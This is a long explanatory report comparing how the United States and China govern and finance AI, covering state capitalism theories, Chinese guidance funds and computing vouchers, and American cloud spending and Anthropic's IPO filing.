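# How the United States and China organise and govern AI, and what this means for their rivalry and for AI safety

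## What state capitalism means, and who builds AI in each country

Today's artificial intelligence (AI) uses large computer models that learn from large amounts of text, images and code, and can then write, program, answer questions or carry out tasks. Companies in the United States and China build nearly all of the most capable models, and most of these companies are private in both countries. But both governments have gained more say over where the companies get money and chips, whom they may sell to and what they may release. Political economists discuss this kind of influence under the term "state capitalism", which means an economy with markets and private profit in which the state intervenes directly in firms and investment to reach its own goals.

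### Some terms from the industry

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Models that were frontier models in 2024 no longer are. The companies, or units of larger companies, that develop frontier models are called labs.

Compute means processing power, which comes mainly from specialised chips. A lab needs it to train a model, which means adjusting billions of internal numbers until the outputs improve, and again every time a customer uses the finished product. Most of this work runs on many chips at once. *China's drive toward self-reliance in artificial intelligence*, a report from MERICS, a Berlin institute that studies China, points out that the ease of linking chips can therefore matter more than the speed of any single one.

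A model's weights are its internal numbers. A model is open-weight if its developer publishes them, so that anyone can download and run it. Customers can use a closed model only through the developer's own app or online service. Developers of open-weight models usually do not publish the training data or training code. MERICS notes that outsiders can adapt such a model but cannot rebuild it from scratch or check what went into it.

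Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another to copy some of its abilities. It does not require the other model's weights. A developer can send a large number of questions to a competitor's service and train on the answers, so keeping a model closed does not prevent distillation.

An export control is a legal rule that requires government permission to send a technology abroad or to give foreigners access to it. The technology may be a chip, a chipmaking machine, software or an AI model.

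### Four accounts of state capitalism

The phrase "state capitalism" began as a term of abuse. *The State and Capitalism in China* (Pearson, Rithmire and Tsai, 2023) traces it to 1896, when the German Social Democrat Wilhelm Liebknecht, accused of favouring state socialism, replied that state socialism was really state capitalism. The phrase came back into fashion after the 2008 financial crisis as a label for countries with state-owned enterprises, national oil companies and sovereign wealth funds. That label covers democracies such as Norway and Brazil as well as China and Russia. The usual tools of state capitalism are cheap credit, subsidies, industrial plans and control over who manages the important firms.

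*Leviathan in Business* (Musacchio and Lazzarini, 2012) defines state capitalism as widespread government influence over the economy through shareholdings, large or small, or through subsidised credit and other privileges for private companies. As a majority investor, the state controls the enterprise, usually appoints its managers and directors, and often groups many such firms under a holding company. As a minority investor, it leaves control with private owners and provides money through, for example, a stake left over from a privatisation, a development-bank loan or a sovereign wealth fund. Their later book, *Reinventing state capitalism* (2014), also covers "national champions", purely private firms with government financial backing. In 2005 figures from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, minority positions made up about a quarter of the companies in which governments held shares.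 Musacchio and Lazzarini caution that some governments kept golden shares, which carry a special right such as a veto, so it is hard to judge a state's power over a company from the size of its stake.

In an AI industry of the majority type, the state would own the labs and appoint the people who run them. In the minority type, the labs would be private, but the state would hold some of their shares and lend them money. In both types, the state's influence over a lab should broadly depend on how much of its funding the state provides, so a lab with ample private money should be freer to ignore official goals than one that depends on public money.

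Pearson and colleagues argue that since the late 2000s China has moved from a familiar state capitalism to party-state capitalism, in which the Communist Party puts its own political security before growth. One sign is the party's influence over companies the state does not own. By the party's count, 1.88 million non-state firms, over 73 per cent of the total, had party cells (units of party members inside the company) by the end of 2017. In 2016 the *People's Daily*, a party newspaper, bought one per cent of an internet company and installed a director who could veto content. Private firms have also taken on the state's work. Private entrepreneurs founded Hikvision and Dahua, which sell most of their surveillance equipment to public bodies, and the payment apps Alipay and WeChat ran the health codes that governed people's movements during the pandemic. Beijing also expects foreign companies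 to observe its political red lines.

Pearson and colleagues concede that it is hard to establish how far the party shapes business decisions, and that the change has affected small and medium-sized firms much less than large ones. They also reject the view that Xi Jinping alone caused the change, since the pressures behind it predate his rise in 2012. For AI, their account implies that control depends more on political sensitivity than on money. If so, officials would watch most closely the models with the largest public audience and the companies with the most data. They would intervene even when doing so visibly slowed growth, and private labs would end up doing public jobs that no contract requires of them.

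S. Alex Yang, who studies operations at London Business School, and Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, describe a similar blurred boundary and see it as a method for developing technology. In *The Rise of the Chinese Platform State* (2026), they liken the Chinese government to a platform company such as Apple or Nvidia. The state sets a direction, opens zones for experiments, arranges public purchases and coordinates technical standards. Private firms then enter and compete, often so hard that few of them make money. Yang and Zhang do not count this as failure, because the whole system gains lower costs, complete supply chains and faster learning. One of their precedents is solar power, where China controls more than 80 per cent of the panel supply chain while many of its producers struggle financially.

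Zhang describes the sequence as "grow, govern, and guard" in an interview with The Innovator, *Angela Zhang On How China Emulates Platform Companies*. The government first attracts firms and customers with subsidies and by being the first buyer of products whose use is still unclear, as it now does with humanoid robots in Shenzhen. It then writes rules for the participants. Once the sector has matured, it stops data, talent, technology and capital from leaking abroad. The method requires a capable state and a very large home market, according to Sinica Podcast's *The Platform State*, a longer conversation with both scholars.

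If this account is right, many private Chinese labs would enter at once and cut prices, and many would fail. Their models would be cheap or free. Public bodies would buy AI before private demand was proven, and the state would hold small stakes in companies in order to steer them. Zhang (2026), in *Are government stakes the key to AI sovereignty*, interprets the state's stake in the Chinese lab DeepSeek this way. Yang and Zhang list misguided investment, chronic overcapacity and inefficiency among the risks of this economic model, and they do not call it superior. They think the United States may well keep its lead if the largest rewards go to whoever first builds artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most kinds of mental work.

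Party-state capitalism and the platform state are both consistent with small state stakes and private ownership, so we can't use the presence of these in AI to choose between the two accounts. They disagree about the state's motive, which should affect when it imposes restrictions. A state acting as a platform operator would wait until an industry had matured, while a party worried about its own security would restrict even a young industry when it saw a threat.

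The Council on Foreign Relations' *State Capitalism in America*, published on 28 October 2025, nine months into Donald Trump's second term, offers a separate definition for the United States. It describes a government that acts as "an activist investor, deal broker, and rentier". As an investor, the government takes stakes in chosen companies, such as its stake of about 10 per cent in the chipmaker Intel, and tries to raise their value. As a broker, it arranges particular deals, such as the sale of the video app TikTok to American buyers. As a rentier, it charges for access. Nvidia and AMD, for example, agreed to give it a 15 per cent cut of sales of advanced chips to China.

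American governments had intervened before, but mostly to rescue failing companies in a crisis or to subsidise a whole sector under published rules. The Council on Foreign Relations sees the habit of directing individual firms in ordinary times as new. It also thinks the pattern fits neither of Musacchio and Lazzarini's modes, because the government's holdings are small but give it considerable leverage over management.

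Under such a system, the government would favour a few AI companies, whose chief executives would each negotiate terms with the president or a cabinet member. Officials would speak of the return on the public's investment. These arrangements might also be fragile. The Council argues that most of the shareholdings lack a sound basis in public spending law, and it expects lawsuits. It reserves a fourth word, thug, for a government that uses the same powers outside the law for political or personal gain. The Council's examples of shareholdings, as of October 2025, were in chips, steel and minerals. None was in an AI lab, so applying the definition to the labs is conjecture.

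### The companies

The three leading American labs are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google, which makes Gemini. Meta, the owner of Facebook, and Elon Musk's xAI also train large models. The labs depend on cloud companies, which rent out compute from their data centres. Amazon, Microsoft and Google held roughly 63 per cent of the world cloud market in the last quarter of 2024, according to *China's AI Policies*, a draft comparison of the two countries by Jernite, Chen and colleagues. The cloud companies also invest in the labs, often with computing credits instead of cash. Nvidia is the world's leading designer of AI chips, and AMD is a rival. Intel designs and manufactures chips, while many other designers rely on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC.

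China's large internet companies are more like Google than OpenAI, since each had a big consumer business before it had a model. Alibaba, an online retailer, runs a major cloud service and makes the Qwen models. Tencent owns WeChat and develops the Hunyuan models. Baidu, a search company, makes Ernie and operates driverless taxis. ByteDance, the parent of TikTok, makes Doubao, which was the most popular consumer AI app in China at the start of 2026. China's AI start-ups include Moonshot AI, Zhipu (now Z.ai), MiniMax and DeepSeek, which grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer. State-backed research institutes such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory also build advanced models, and they train many of the people the companies later hire.

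Huawei, the telecommunications firm, is central to China's AI hardware effort. It designs the Ascend AI chips and writes the software that runs on them. Cambricon and Moore Threads design competing chips. All three need a manufacturer, and in 2025 Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC) was the only Chinese company able to make advanced 7-nanometre chips. MERICS reports that Huawei had access to as much as 70 per cent of that capacity. It also finds that direct state support was heaviest for chips and much lighter for models and applications.

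Jernite and colleagues estimate that companies with major stakes in AI accounted for about 38 per cent of the value of American listed shares on 30 June 2026, and about 23 per cent of the Chinese equivalent, counting the largest private labs as though they were listed. The estimate is rough, and it understates the Chinese share because it leaves out Huawei, for which no defensible valuation exists. At that date investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion and OpenAI at $852 billion. Both were still private and preparing to list their shares.

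### The public bodies

In China, state ministries issue most of the rules, but the party holds the power behind them. Some state agencies are also party bodies, according to Sheehan's *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, a guide to the Chinese bureaucracy that followed the May 2026 summit between Trump and Xi. The internet regulator, for example, is also the office of a party commission that Xi once chaired and his chief of staff, Cai Qi, now runs. Sheehan warns that outsiders can see little of the rivalry among these bodies, and that parts of his account are informed speculation.

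The agency leading China's AI policy has changed with the leadership's priorities. In *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, Singer and Sheehan (2025) write that the Ministry of Science and Technology led from 2017 to early 2020, when growth was the priority, and that the internet regulator led during the crackdown on technology companies that followed. After ChatGPT appeared and the economy slowed, the state planning agency gained influence alongside the regulator. Singer and Sheehan infer that Beijing generally tightens control when it feels technologically strong and loosens it when it feels behind. They base this on only a few cycles, and they acknowledge that the latest one, with strong labs and a weak economy, does not fit the earlier pattern.

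American powers over AI are spread among departments that no single AI agency coordinates.

| Body | What it can do |
|---|---|
| **United States** | |
| White House | Issues executive orders and negotiates with individual companies; its Office of Science and Technology Policy advises the president |
| Department of Commerce | Runs export controls through its Bureau of Industry and Security; tests models through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation; has taken shares in companies |
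| Department of Defense | Buys AI for the armed forces; has invested in a supplier of critical minerals |
| Department of the Treasury | Restricts American investment in Chinese technology; appeared in May 2026 to be leading on AI talks with Beijing |
| Federal Trade Commission | Polices competition, including ties between cloud companies and labs |
| Congress | Makes law, raises taxes and authorises spending |
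| **China** | |
| Party commissions | Set political direction and approve major policies |
| State Council (the cabinet) | Issues national development plans, including those for AI |
| National Development and Reform Commission | Plans the economy, coordinates AI policy across ministries and leads the programme to spread AI use |
| Cyberspace Administration of China | Writes and enforces binding AI rules; requires firms to register and test models before public release |
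| Ministry of Science and Technology | Advises the leadership on science and funds large research projects |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Promotes industrial uses of AI and sets technical standards |
| Ministry of Commerce | Handles export controls |
| Ministry of Foreign Affairs | Leads AI diplomacy |
| State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission | Holds the state's shares in its largest enterprises and appoints their managers |
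| National AI fund | Invests state money in AI companies |
| Provinces and cities | Subsidise, buy from and invest in local firms |

### Turning points, 2017 to 2026

Most of the dates up to January 2026 appear in Singer and Sheehan's history or in the timeline in MERICS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a regularly updated overview.

- 2017: China's State Council publishes the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan.
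- November 2020: Beijing blocks the stock-market listing of Ant Group, the owner of Alipay.
- March 2022: Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms take effect.
- October 2022: Washington restricts exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China.
- November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- July 2023: China issues its rules for generative AI services.
- November 2023: China and the United States both sign the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety.
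- May 2024: American and Chinese officials hold their first talks on AI risk, in Geneva.
- January 2025: DeepSeek releases its R1 model. China launches a state-backed AI fund of 60 billion yuan.
- April 2025: Xi calls for an "independent and controllable" Chinese AI industry.
- August 2025: The State Council introduces the AI Plus strategy.
- October 2025: The American government's shareholdings now include Intel.
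- March 2026: China adopts its Five-Year Plan for 2026 to 2030.
- 8 May 2026: Three Chinese agencies release what Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* describes as the country's first such framework, covering systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf.
- Mid-May 2026: Trump and Xi meet in Beijing, and their governments announce a dialogue on AI.
- Mid-2026: China's national AI fund takes a small stake in DeepSeek.

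## How China's plans turn into money, computing power and customers for AI firms

China's central government sets the targets for AI, but most of the direct financial support for firms comes from provinces and cities. The State Council's 2017 plan aimed to put the country at the forefront of AI by 2030. To carry it out, the Ministry of Science and Technology named 15 companies as "national champions" between 2017 and 2019 and gave each a field (Cheng and Lim, 2025, *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path*). Baidu got driverless cars, Tencent medical imaging and iFlytek voice recognition. The 2017 goals were ambitious but vague, and the AI Plus policy of August 2025 added numerical targets.

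### One target, from Beijing to a firm

The State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), the main AI Plus document, sets a target "penetration rate" for smart devices and AI agents of more than 70 per cent by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. The devices include AI-equipped phones, computers, cars, robots and household appliances. The State Council gave no method for measuring the rate, and consumers could help to meet the target just by replacing their phones. *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition*, an essay in the policy journal American Affairs, describes the 70 per cent as the degree of integration across six broad areas of the economy and society, but the State Council's figure applies only to devices and agents. The essay treats Beijing's numbers more as signs of direction than as exact goals, and that seems the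 right way to read this target.

Ministries then write versions for their own fields. The planning and energy agencies produced one for energy in 2025, and the Ministry of Education's *"AI + Education" Action Plan* (2026) followed in April. The version for factories, which the industry ministry and other agencies issued in January 2026, is the most concrete. By 2027 the agencies want three to five general-purpose industrial models at work in manufacturing, 500 demonstration projects and 1,000 industrial agents, which officials can count much more easily than they can measure penetration. The agencies will also select 1,000 benchmark enterprises, according to *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative*, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

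Suppose a start-up in Hangzhou, the home of Alibaba and DeepSeek, builds an agent that spots defects on a production line. The city will pay up to 60 per cent of the cost of renting computing power. It also awards five million yuan for AI products for manufacturing and heavy industry, five times what it pays a developer for making a model open. A city fund, planned at about $13 billion, could buy some of the company's shares. Other local governments offer free office space and guarantee loans to founders. If the product works, a public body may become an early customer, since the State Council wants governments to use their purchasing to support AI.

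Hangzhou was offering its rewards by July 2024, a year before AI Plus, so the central policy partly endorsed what cities were already doing. American Affairs describes a system in which one place tries a scheme and ambitious officials elsewhere copy it if it succeeds.

Cities can also help a company by regulating it lightly, which costs them almost no money but transfers some of the risk to the public. Cheng and Lim give the example of Wuhan, which let Baidu run a commercial service of fully driverless taxis in 2022, when China had no national law on who was liable for their accidents. Baidu had more than 400 of these taxis there by 2024, and one collided with a pedestrian that year. In Shenzhen, the delivery company Meituan began commercial drone trials in 2021 and received the national aviation regulator's approval only in 2023.

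### Computing power at a discount

In December 2023 the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, encouraged local governments to issue computing vouchers. With these vouchers, the city pays part of the bill when a company rents time in a data centre to train its model. The city's share is typically 30 to 60 per cent, according to American Affairs, which gives terms for four cities.

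| City | What it pays |
|---|---|
| Beijing | 40 per cent of the cost of Chinese-made computing power, 30 per cent for foreign-made |
| Shanghai | 80 per cent of training fees |
| Shenzhen | 50 per cent for established firms, up to 60 per cent for start-ups |
| Hangzhou | Up to 60 per cent, with single vouchers worth as much as $1.1 million |

Beijing's two rates also give AI companies a reason to use Chinese chips. Most vouchers are worth between $140,000 and $200,000, enough to help a small company a great deal but too little to matter much to a frontier lab. Shenzhen also has a larger scheme that provides up to 500 million yuan (about $69 million) a year for developing and training models.

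The planning agency's other large project is Eastern Data, Western Computing, launched in 2022. It sends computing work from the crowded coast to eight national hubs, many of them in inland provinces with cheap land and power. Guizhou, a poor and mountainous province with almost no AI research of its own, has benefited. It has more than 50 data centres, and the local power supplier built five substations and 130 dedicated transmission lines for one cluster.

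Yet Guizhou's total AI computing power is projected to equal roughly 47,000 Nvidia H100 chips in 2026, about a quarter of what xAI has at a single site in Memphis, Tennessee. American Affairs attributes the gap partly to US export controls and partly to US labs' stronger belief that more compute produces better models. Chinese planners can quickly provide land, buildings and power lines, but they can't do the same with advanced chips.

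The five-year plan of March 2026 continues both efforts. In it, the government promises to lower computing costs for small and medium-sized firms and encourages public bodies to buy computing services and lease computing power. It will also study whether to build "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters (*15th Five-Year Plan*, Euclera's English text).

### Guidance funds and who bears their losses

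Governments in China usually buy stakes in companies through guidance funds. Under the State Council General Office's *Promoting the High-Quality Development of Government Investment Funds* (2025), these funds take money from a government budget, alone or together with "social capital", and buy shares in companies in industries that the government wants to develop. The term "social capital" is misleading in English because it covers all money from outside the budget, including money from state-owned enterprises and state banks.

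*Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng and colleagues, 2024) explains that most of these funds are limited partnerships. The general partner, typically a government agency, makes the investment decisions and keeps a veto. The limited partners, often state enterprises or banks, contribute capital. The government's own share comes from taxes and land sales.

About 73 per cent of the money goes into other funds before it reaches a company. In January 2026, for example, three Shanghai funds chose 17 smaller funds to invest in, six of them for AI. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai boosts key industries with new fund investments* (2026) reports that the city funds contributed 4.71 billion yuan and that the smaller funds total 22.89 billion. Each yuan from the city funds therefore helped to direct nearly five, though some of the rest may also have been public money.

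If the companies fail, the partners share the loss on the terms they agreed, and the 2025 rules require funds to treat all investors fairly when they do so. Some funds have only government money, so the public bears every loss. One is Shanghai's 10-billion-yuan, 15-year fund for future industries, according to China Daily's *Shanghai fund to start selecting sub-funds soon* (2025). Even in mixed funds the private share may be small. Caixin Global's *Over 80% of First-Tier Market Is State-Owned* (2024) describes the market for new investment in unlisted companies, and reports that one venture firm, Dingxing Quantum, had raised 90 per cent of its partners' capital from the state.

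Officials and fund managers also worry about being blamed for losses. A manager who expects punishment will avoid the young companies that the funds are supposed to help. The State Council therefore told evaluators in January 2025 not to judge a fund by one project or one year, and encouraged them to excuse managers who had followed proper procedures.

The 2025 rules also bar local governments from setting up funds to attract investment to their area. Many had required companies to invest locally in return for money from their funds, and Caixin Global's *Balancing Safety, Returns and Local Economic Benefits* (2025) warns that such demands favour projects that serve the local economy over more innovative ones. The State Council encourages governments to reduce or drop these local quotas. *China Issues First National Framework for Gov't Investment Funds* (Zhu, 2026) reports that the planning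 agency and three ministries issued 14 more measures a year later, again partly to prevent regions from duplicating each other's investments.

The National AI Industry Investment Fund has the same legal form, but nearly all its money comes from the third round of China's semiconductor fund, known as the Big Fund. The finance ministry, six large state banks and other state bodies set up that round in May 2024 with 344 billion yuan. *China's National AI Fund Signals Strategic Shift* (zhangxinyue, TMTPost, 2025) reports that the AI fund followed on 17 January 2025 with 60.06 billion yuan, of which the chip fund supplied 60 billion as the only limited partner. Guozhi Investment, a state-backed firm in Shanghai, manages the AI fund.

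Beijing financed the AI fund by moving about a sixth of the new chip money into it. The fund will run for 13 years and is meant to back small, early-stage companies working on computing power, algorithms, data and applications. Provinces that want national money usually have to add some of their own. Losses on the national share pass back through the chip fund to the finance ministry and the banks.

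### Many entrants and thin profits

Cheng and Lim explain that local officials' promotion depends partly on growth and technological progress in their own area, so they have a personal interest in having AI companies there rather than in the next province. It can therefore make sense for each province to support its own AI firms even when the country already has too many. China had about 5,100 AI firms in 2025, according to *Forged in a Knife Fight* (Lin, 2026). Anhui province openly gives regional competition as the reason for its AI investments. In July 2025 Xi complained that provinces were crowding into the same few industries, including AI and computing power.

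Chinese commentators call the result "involution", or *neijuan*, meaning competition that exhausts everyone and leaves few better off. The market for AI models is especially prone to it. Developers spend heavily on training before they sell anything, and once a model is trained, they gain from selling it at almost any price above the cost of running it. Business customers can also often switch easily to a rival.

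In May 2024 ByteDance cut the price of its Doubao model for businesses by 99 per cent. Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent followed within days, and many mid-sized developers could not keep up. In May 2026 DeepSeek announced that its 75 per cent price cut for V4-Pro would be permanent. Lin expected rivals to respond with further cuts.

Local subsidies explain the number of companies better than they explain these prices. ByteDance and Alibaba have large consumer businesses and could afford a price war without help from a city. Lin argues that market forces have driven China's rise in AI as much as the state has, and that Beijing struggles to control the competition its policies helped to create. In Yang and Zhang's account of the platform state, the government sets up such contests on purpose. Xi's complaint suggests that, either way, the government got more competition than it wanted.

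### What public money and contracts achieved

Beraja and colleagues conducted the largest study of the government funds, following the investments of 1,863 funds through as many as four layers of ownership. The funds invested $912 billion in the decade to mid-2023, about as much per year as the United States spent on all its industrial policies. Between 2000 and 2023 they put $184 billion into 9,623 AI firms. The researchers identified these firms by searching business registrations for keywords, including "big data", "robotics" and "automation" as well as "machine learning", so much of the $184 billion probably went to companies that have little to do with frontier models.

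Private venture funds cluster in the rich coastal provinces, while government funds are spread more evenly and have a relatively large presence in poorer ones. Government funds also chose weaker companies, which had produced a third as much AI software at the time of investment as privately backed firms had. The government-backed firms then increased their software output faster, by around 500 per cent by the end of 2023, but the privately backed firms still produced more in total.

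Beraja and colleagues think this growth is hard to reconcile with theories in which officials simply waste the money, but they say it is still unclear whether the returns justify the cost. A company that starts with very few products also needs only a few more to show impressive growth, and the study cannot show how the same firms would have done without the investment.

Beraja and colleagues also looked at 4,115 AI firms that had both government and private investors. In about 71 per cent of cases the government invested first, and private investors were more likely to follow when a government fund had chosen the company directly than when the government's money had come through another fund. The private investors may have trusted the officials' judgement. They may also have expected a company with official backing to get favours, which Beraja and colleagues do not rule out.

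In a field experiment in China's venture capital market, Colonnelli, Li and Liu (*Investing with the Government*, 2023) found that the average firm disliked investors with government ties. The best-performing firms disliked them most, mainly because they feared political interference in their decisions. This may be one reason why government funds end up with weaker companies.

A public contract can give a company data as well as income. Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022), in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, tested this on Chinese facial-recognition firms that worked for the police. They classed a contract as data-rich if the police agency's area had more high-resolution surveillance cameras than the median, and data-scarce if it had fewer. Every firm in the comparison had a police contract, so the general benefits of working for the government should largely cancel out.

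Over three years, the firms with data-rich contracts released about two more new commercial products than the others. The two groups had shown no such difference before the contracts. The researchers concluded that extra capital, reputation or political connections could not explain the result. *AI-tocracy*, a related paper by Beraja, Kao and colleagues, found that local unrest led governments to buy more facial recognition. So this demand, and the innovation it produced, came partly from the state's wish to control its citizens.

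Cheng and Lim doubt that companies can make much use of government data. They examined contracts, including one for a system that Yitu, a facial-recognition company, supplied to railway police in Nanjing. Yitu had to hand over the source code it wrote for the job, keep no copies, and return and delete the data. Huawei's contract to run cloud services for Sichuan province includes a penalty of 30 per cent of the contract's value if it keeps information it should have destroyed. Cheng and Lim think companies innovate after winning contracts because they are paid to build custom products.

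These contracts show what the companies promised, which may differ from what they did, and Cheng and Lim accept that informal data-sharing may exist. Their explanation also doesn't easily account for the main finding of the facial-recognition study, since firms with data-scarce contracts had custom work to do as well. But the Yitu contract is a problem for the view that firms benefit from government data. A company can benefit from police video without keeping it by reusing an algorithm trained on it, but it can't lawfully do so if it must also give up the code.

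The statistical evidence is stronger, at least for facial recognition, but I would be wary of extending it to language models. Police cameras record faces on a scale no private company could match. DeepSeek, by contrast, trained its models on web pages and public datasets, according to Cheng and Lim.

### Waste and learning

The strongest warning about the AI fund is the record of the chip industry, which supplied its money. Fortune (2024) reported when the third Big Fund was set up that China's earlier efforts to build a chip industry had mixed results, with high-profile successes but also notable failures and corruption scandals. Beraja and colleagues point out that, for government funds in general, corruption remains a risk wherever officials have wide discretion over which companies receive investment.

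Yang and Zhang reply that an industry can have to accept too many entrants in order to learn quickly. This works only if failed companies close and what their staff learned reaches the survivors. Both seem to happen among companies that make AI models. The price war has left fewer mid-sized firms, and Lin describes leading companies constantly hiring each other's researchers. The argument is weaker for chips, where a failed project can leave behind an expensive factory that nobody needs. No study cited here weighs the value of the learning against the cost of the failures, but the central government's repeated orders against duplication suggest that it considers the present cost too high.

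### Whose money the leading labs used

China's best-known labs relied mainly on private money. DeepSeek closed its first funding round only in June 2026, raising more than 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion), according to The Information. That was almost a year and a half after it released R1, the model that made it famous. The national AI fund's small stake in DeepSeek also dates from mid-2026. Cheng and Lim's figures for December 2024 show no state shareholding in the parent companies of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. The state held an average of 6.17 per cent of the 15 national champions, and had no stake in ten of them.

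Zhipu is a partial exception, as it had raised $257 million in state-backed investments by March 2025. No reliable total exists for the private share across all the labs, and shareholdings don't include subsidies, cheap premises or public contracts. For a rough sense of scale, DeepSeek's single round was worth more than four-fifths of what the national AI fund has to invest over 13 years, and several thousand times Hangzhou's largest computing voucher.

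## How private capital pays for American AI, and what Washington adds

American labs also run mainly on private money, in far larger amounts, and much of it comes from the companies that sell them computing power. Cloud companies use cash from older businesses such as advertising, online retail and office software to build data centres. They and some chip companies also invest in the labs. The labs use this money, along with venture capital and customers' payments, to rent the data centres. The rent helps the cloud companies persuade shareholders and lenders to pay for more building.

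### Cash first, then bonds

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent more than $210 billion on long-lived assets such as buildings and servers in the third quarter of 2026, 84 per cent more than a year earlier (Fitzgerald 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*). Fitzgerald expects this capital spending to total about a trillion dollars in 2027.

Until 2026 these companies could pay for their data centres with cash from their operations. *Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In* (Ehsan, 2026) finds that the four and Oracle spent $556.9 billion on capital projects in the first nine months of the year, while their operations brought in $542.9 billion. Spending had not exceeded operating cash in any year since the data began in 2011. The companies cut share buybacks by 83 per cent, and Alphabet, Google's parent, raised about $41 billion by selling shares and borrowing. Microsoft could still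 cover its spending, but in October it sold dollar bonds for the first time since 2017.

Debt for the AI build-out passed $680 billion by October 2026, about five times the total for 2023, according to Moltzen's *The $50 Billion Week and the Buildout's Debt Challenge* (2026). EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026) also gives a lower estimate, and explains that the higher one, from the Federal Reserve, still leaves out some private placements. 董's *AI争夺资本！全球债券发售量已破历史记录*, written for a Chinese financial site, cites Bloomberg data ranking Amazon as the world's fourth-largest bond issuer of the year, behind Germany, the European Union and Italy.

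Lenders have started to demand higher returns. Yields on investment-grade bonds for American data-centre projects reached 7.2 per cent, and in October investors sold off the bonds of CoreWeave, a riskier borrower that rents computing power to Meta and others. In *Who pays for the AI revolution?*, Brill (2026) argues that credit may determine how fast AI develops. Brill manages bonds, which may influence this view, but the cash figures support the argument.

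Some obligations do not appear as debt. Meta owns 20 per cent of data-centre projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion, and will pay rent on the buildings from 2028 and 2029. According to Moltzen, the Federal Reserve counts more than $3 trillion in off-balance-sheet leases and guarantees among companies in the AI build-out.

### Anthropic's accounts

To sell shares to the public, Anthropic had to publish a prospectus, which gives an unusually full view of a lab's finances. In 2025 its revenue grew twelvefold and it made an operating loss of more than $8 billion, according to Almazora (2026), in *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill*. Its net loss was $42 billion, but Dina (2026), in *'We must pay Google the difference'*, attributes $34 billion of that to an accounting charge.

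The charge comes from convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. When investors raise their estimate of Anthropic's value, those shares are worth more, and accounting rules require Anthropic to record the increase as a loss. This lowers its net result, although no cash leaves the company.

Anthropic's cash position was much better. In the first half of 2026 revenue was $16.3 billion, fourteen times the figure a year earlier, and operations brought in $3.93 billion in cash (Tully, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*). Third-quarter revenue reached $17 billion. But the company made an operating loss of $567 million that quarter, after a profit of $974 million in the second (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). It mainly blamed computing power bought on expensive short-term contracts. It also took a $2 billion non-cash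 charge for matching its employees' donations. The net loss of $23.3 billion again came mostly from the notes.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. Anthropic's capital spending in the first half of 2026 was only $482 million. A frontier lab can spend so little of its own capital because other companies build its data centres. But Anthropic has begun to buy chips for some sites itself, and Tully estimates that chips and other equipment make up about 80 per cent of a data centre's cost.

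Anthropic's future obligations are much larger than its past spending. By November it had committed to spend about $895.4 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, including at least $121.3 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $44.9 billion with Microsoft. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) says the company owes these three amounts whether or not it uses the capacity. The payments fall due only as the cloud companies deliver, and the Amazon contract runs until April 2036. Even so, the full commitment equals about thirteen years of revenue at the third-quarter rate.

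Anthropic's share offering on 19 November 2026 raised $81.3 billion. It was the largest initial public offering ever, ahead of the one in June that raised $75 billion for SpaceX, the owner of xAI (CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026)). Anthropic sold the shares at $83. They closed at $97.17, which valued the company at about $1.75 trillion (The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026)), up from $965 billion in its funding round of late May. The proceeds and the $146.6 billion in cash, investments and available credit that Anthropic had in September would together cover about a quarter of its commitments, so the rest must come from sales growth or new investors.

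### Suppliers that invest in their customers

Amazon had invested $18 billion in Anthropic by October 2026, and Google held an option to buy $10 billion of Anthropic's shares, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026). Both companies also sell Anthropic computing power. According to the contracts examined in Rijo's *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (2026), Google can make $30 billion of funding depend on Anthropic's revenue, and Amazon's further funding depends on computing capacity. Amazon may not own more than 12 per cent of Anthropic.

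The chip company Broadcom has the most circular arrangement, in effect lending a customer the price of its own product. An Anthropic subsidiary leases chips from Broadcom and owes it a fee every quarter. Instead of paying cash, Anthropic can give Broadcom notes promising to pay later, up to a total of $42 billion, but it can never draw the money as cash. Interest of 9 per cent a year is added to the debt, and the rate on new notes rises to 13 per cent if Anthropic is in breach of the agreement.

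Such loans have gone badly before. In the late 1990s Lucent and Nortel, which made telecommunications equipment, lent young telecommunications companies the money to buy it, and lost much of that money when those customers failed. When a supplier finances its own sales, demand can look stronger than it is.

Anthropic's figures suggest that outside demand is real. Amazon's $18 billion is only about a sixth of what Anthropic must pay Amazon. Tully reports that about 11,900 businesses were each bringing Anthropic more than $100,000 a year, up from 950 in September 2025. But 48 per cent of first-half revenue came through the cloud companies' online marketplaces, so the same few companies supply Anthropic, own shares in it and sell its products. Google also competes with it directly.

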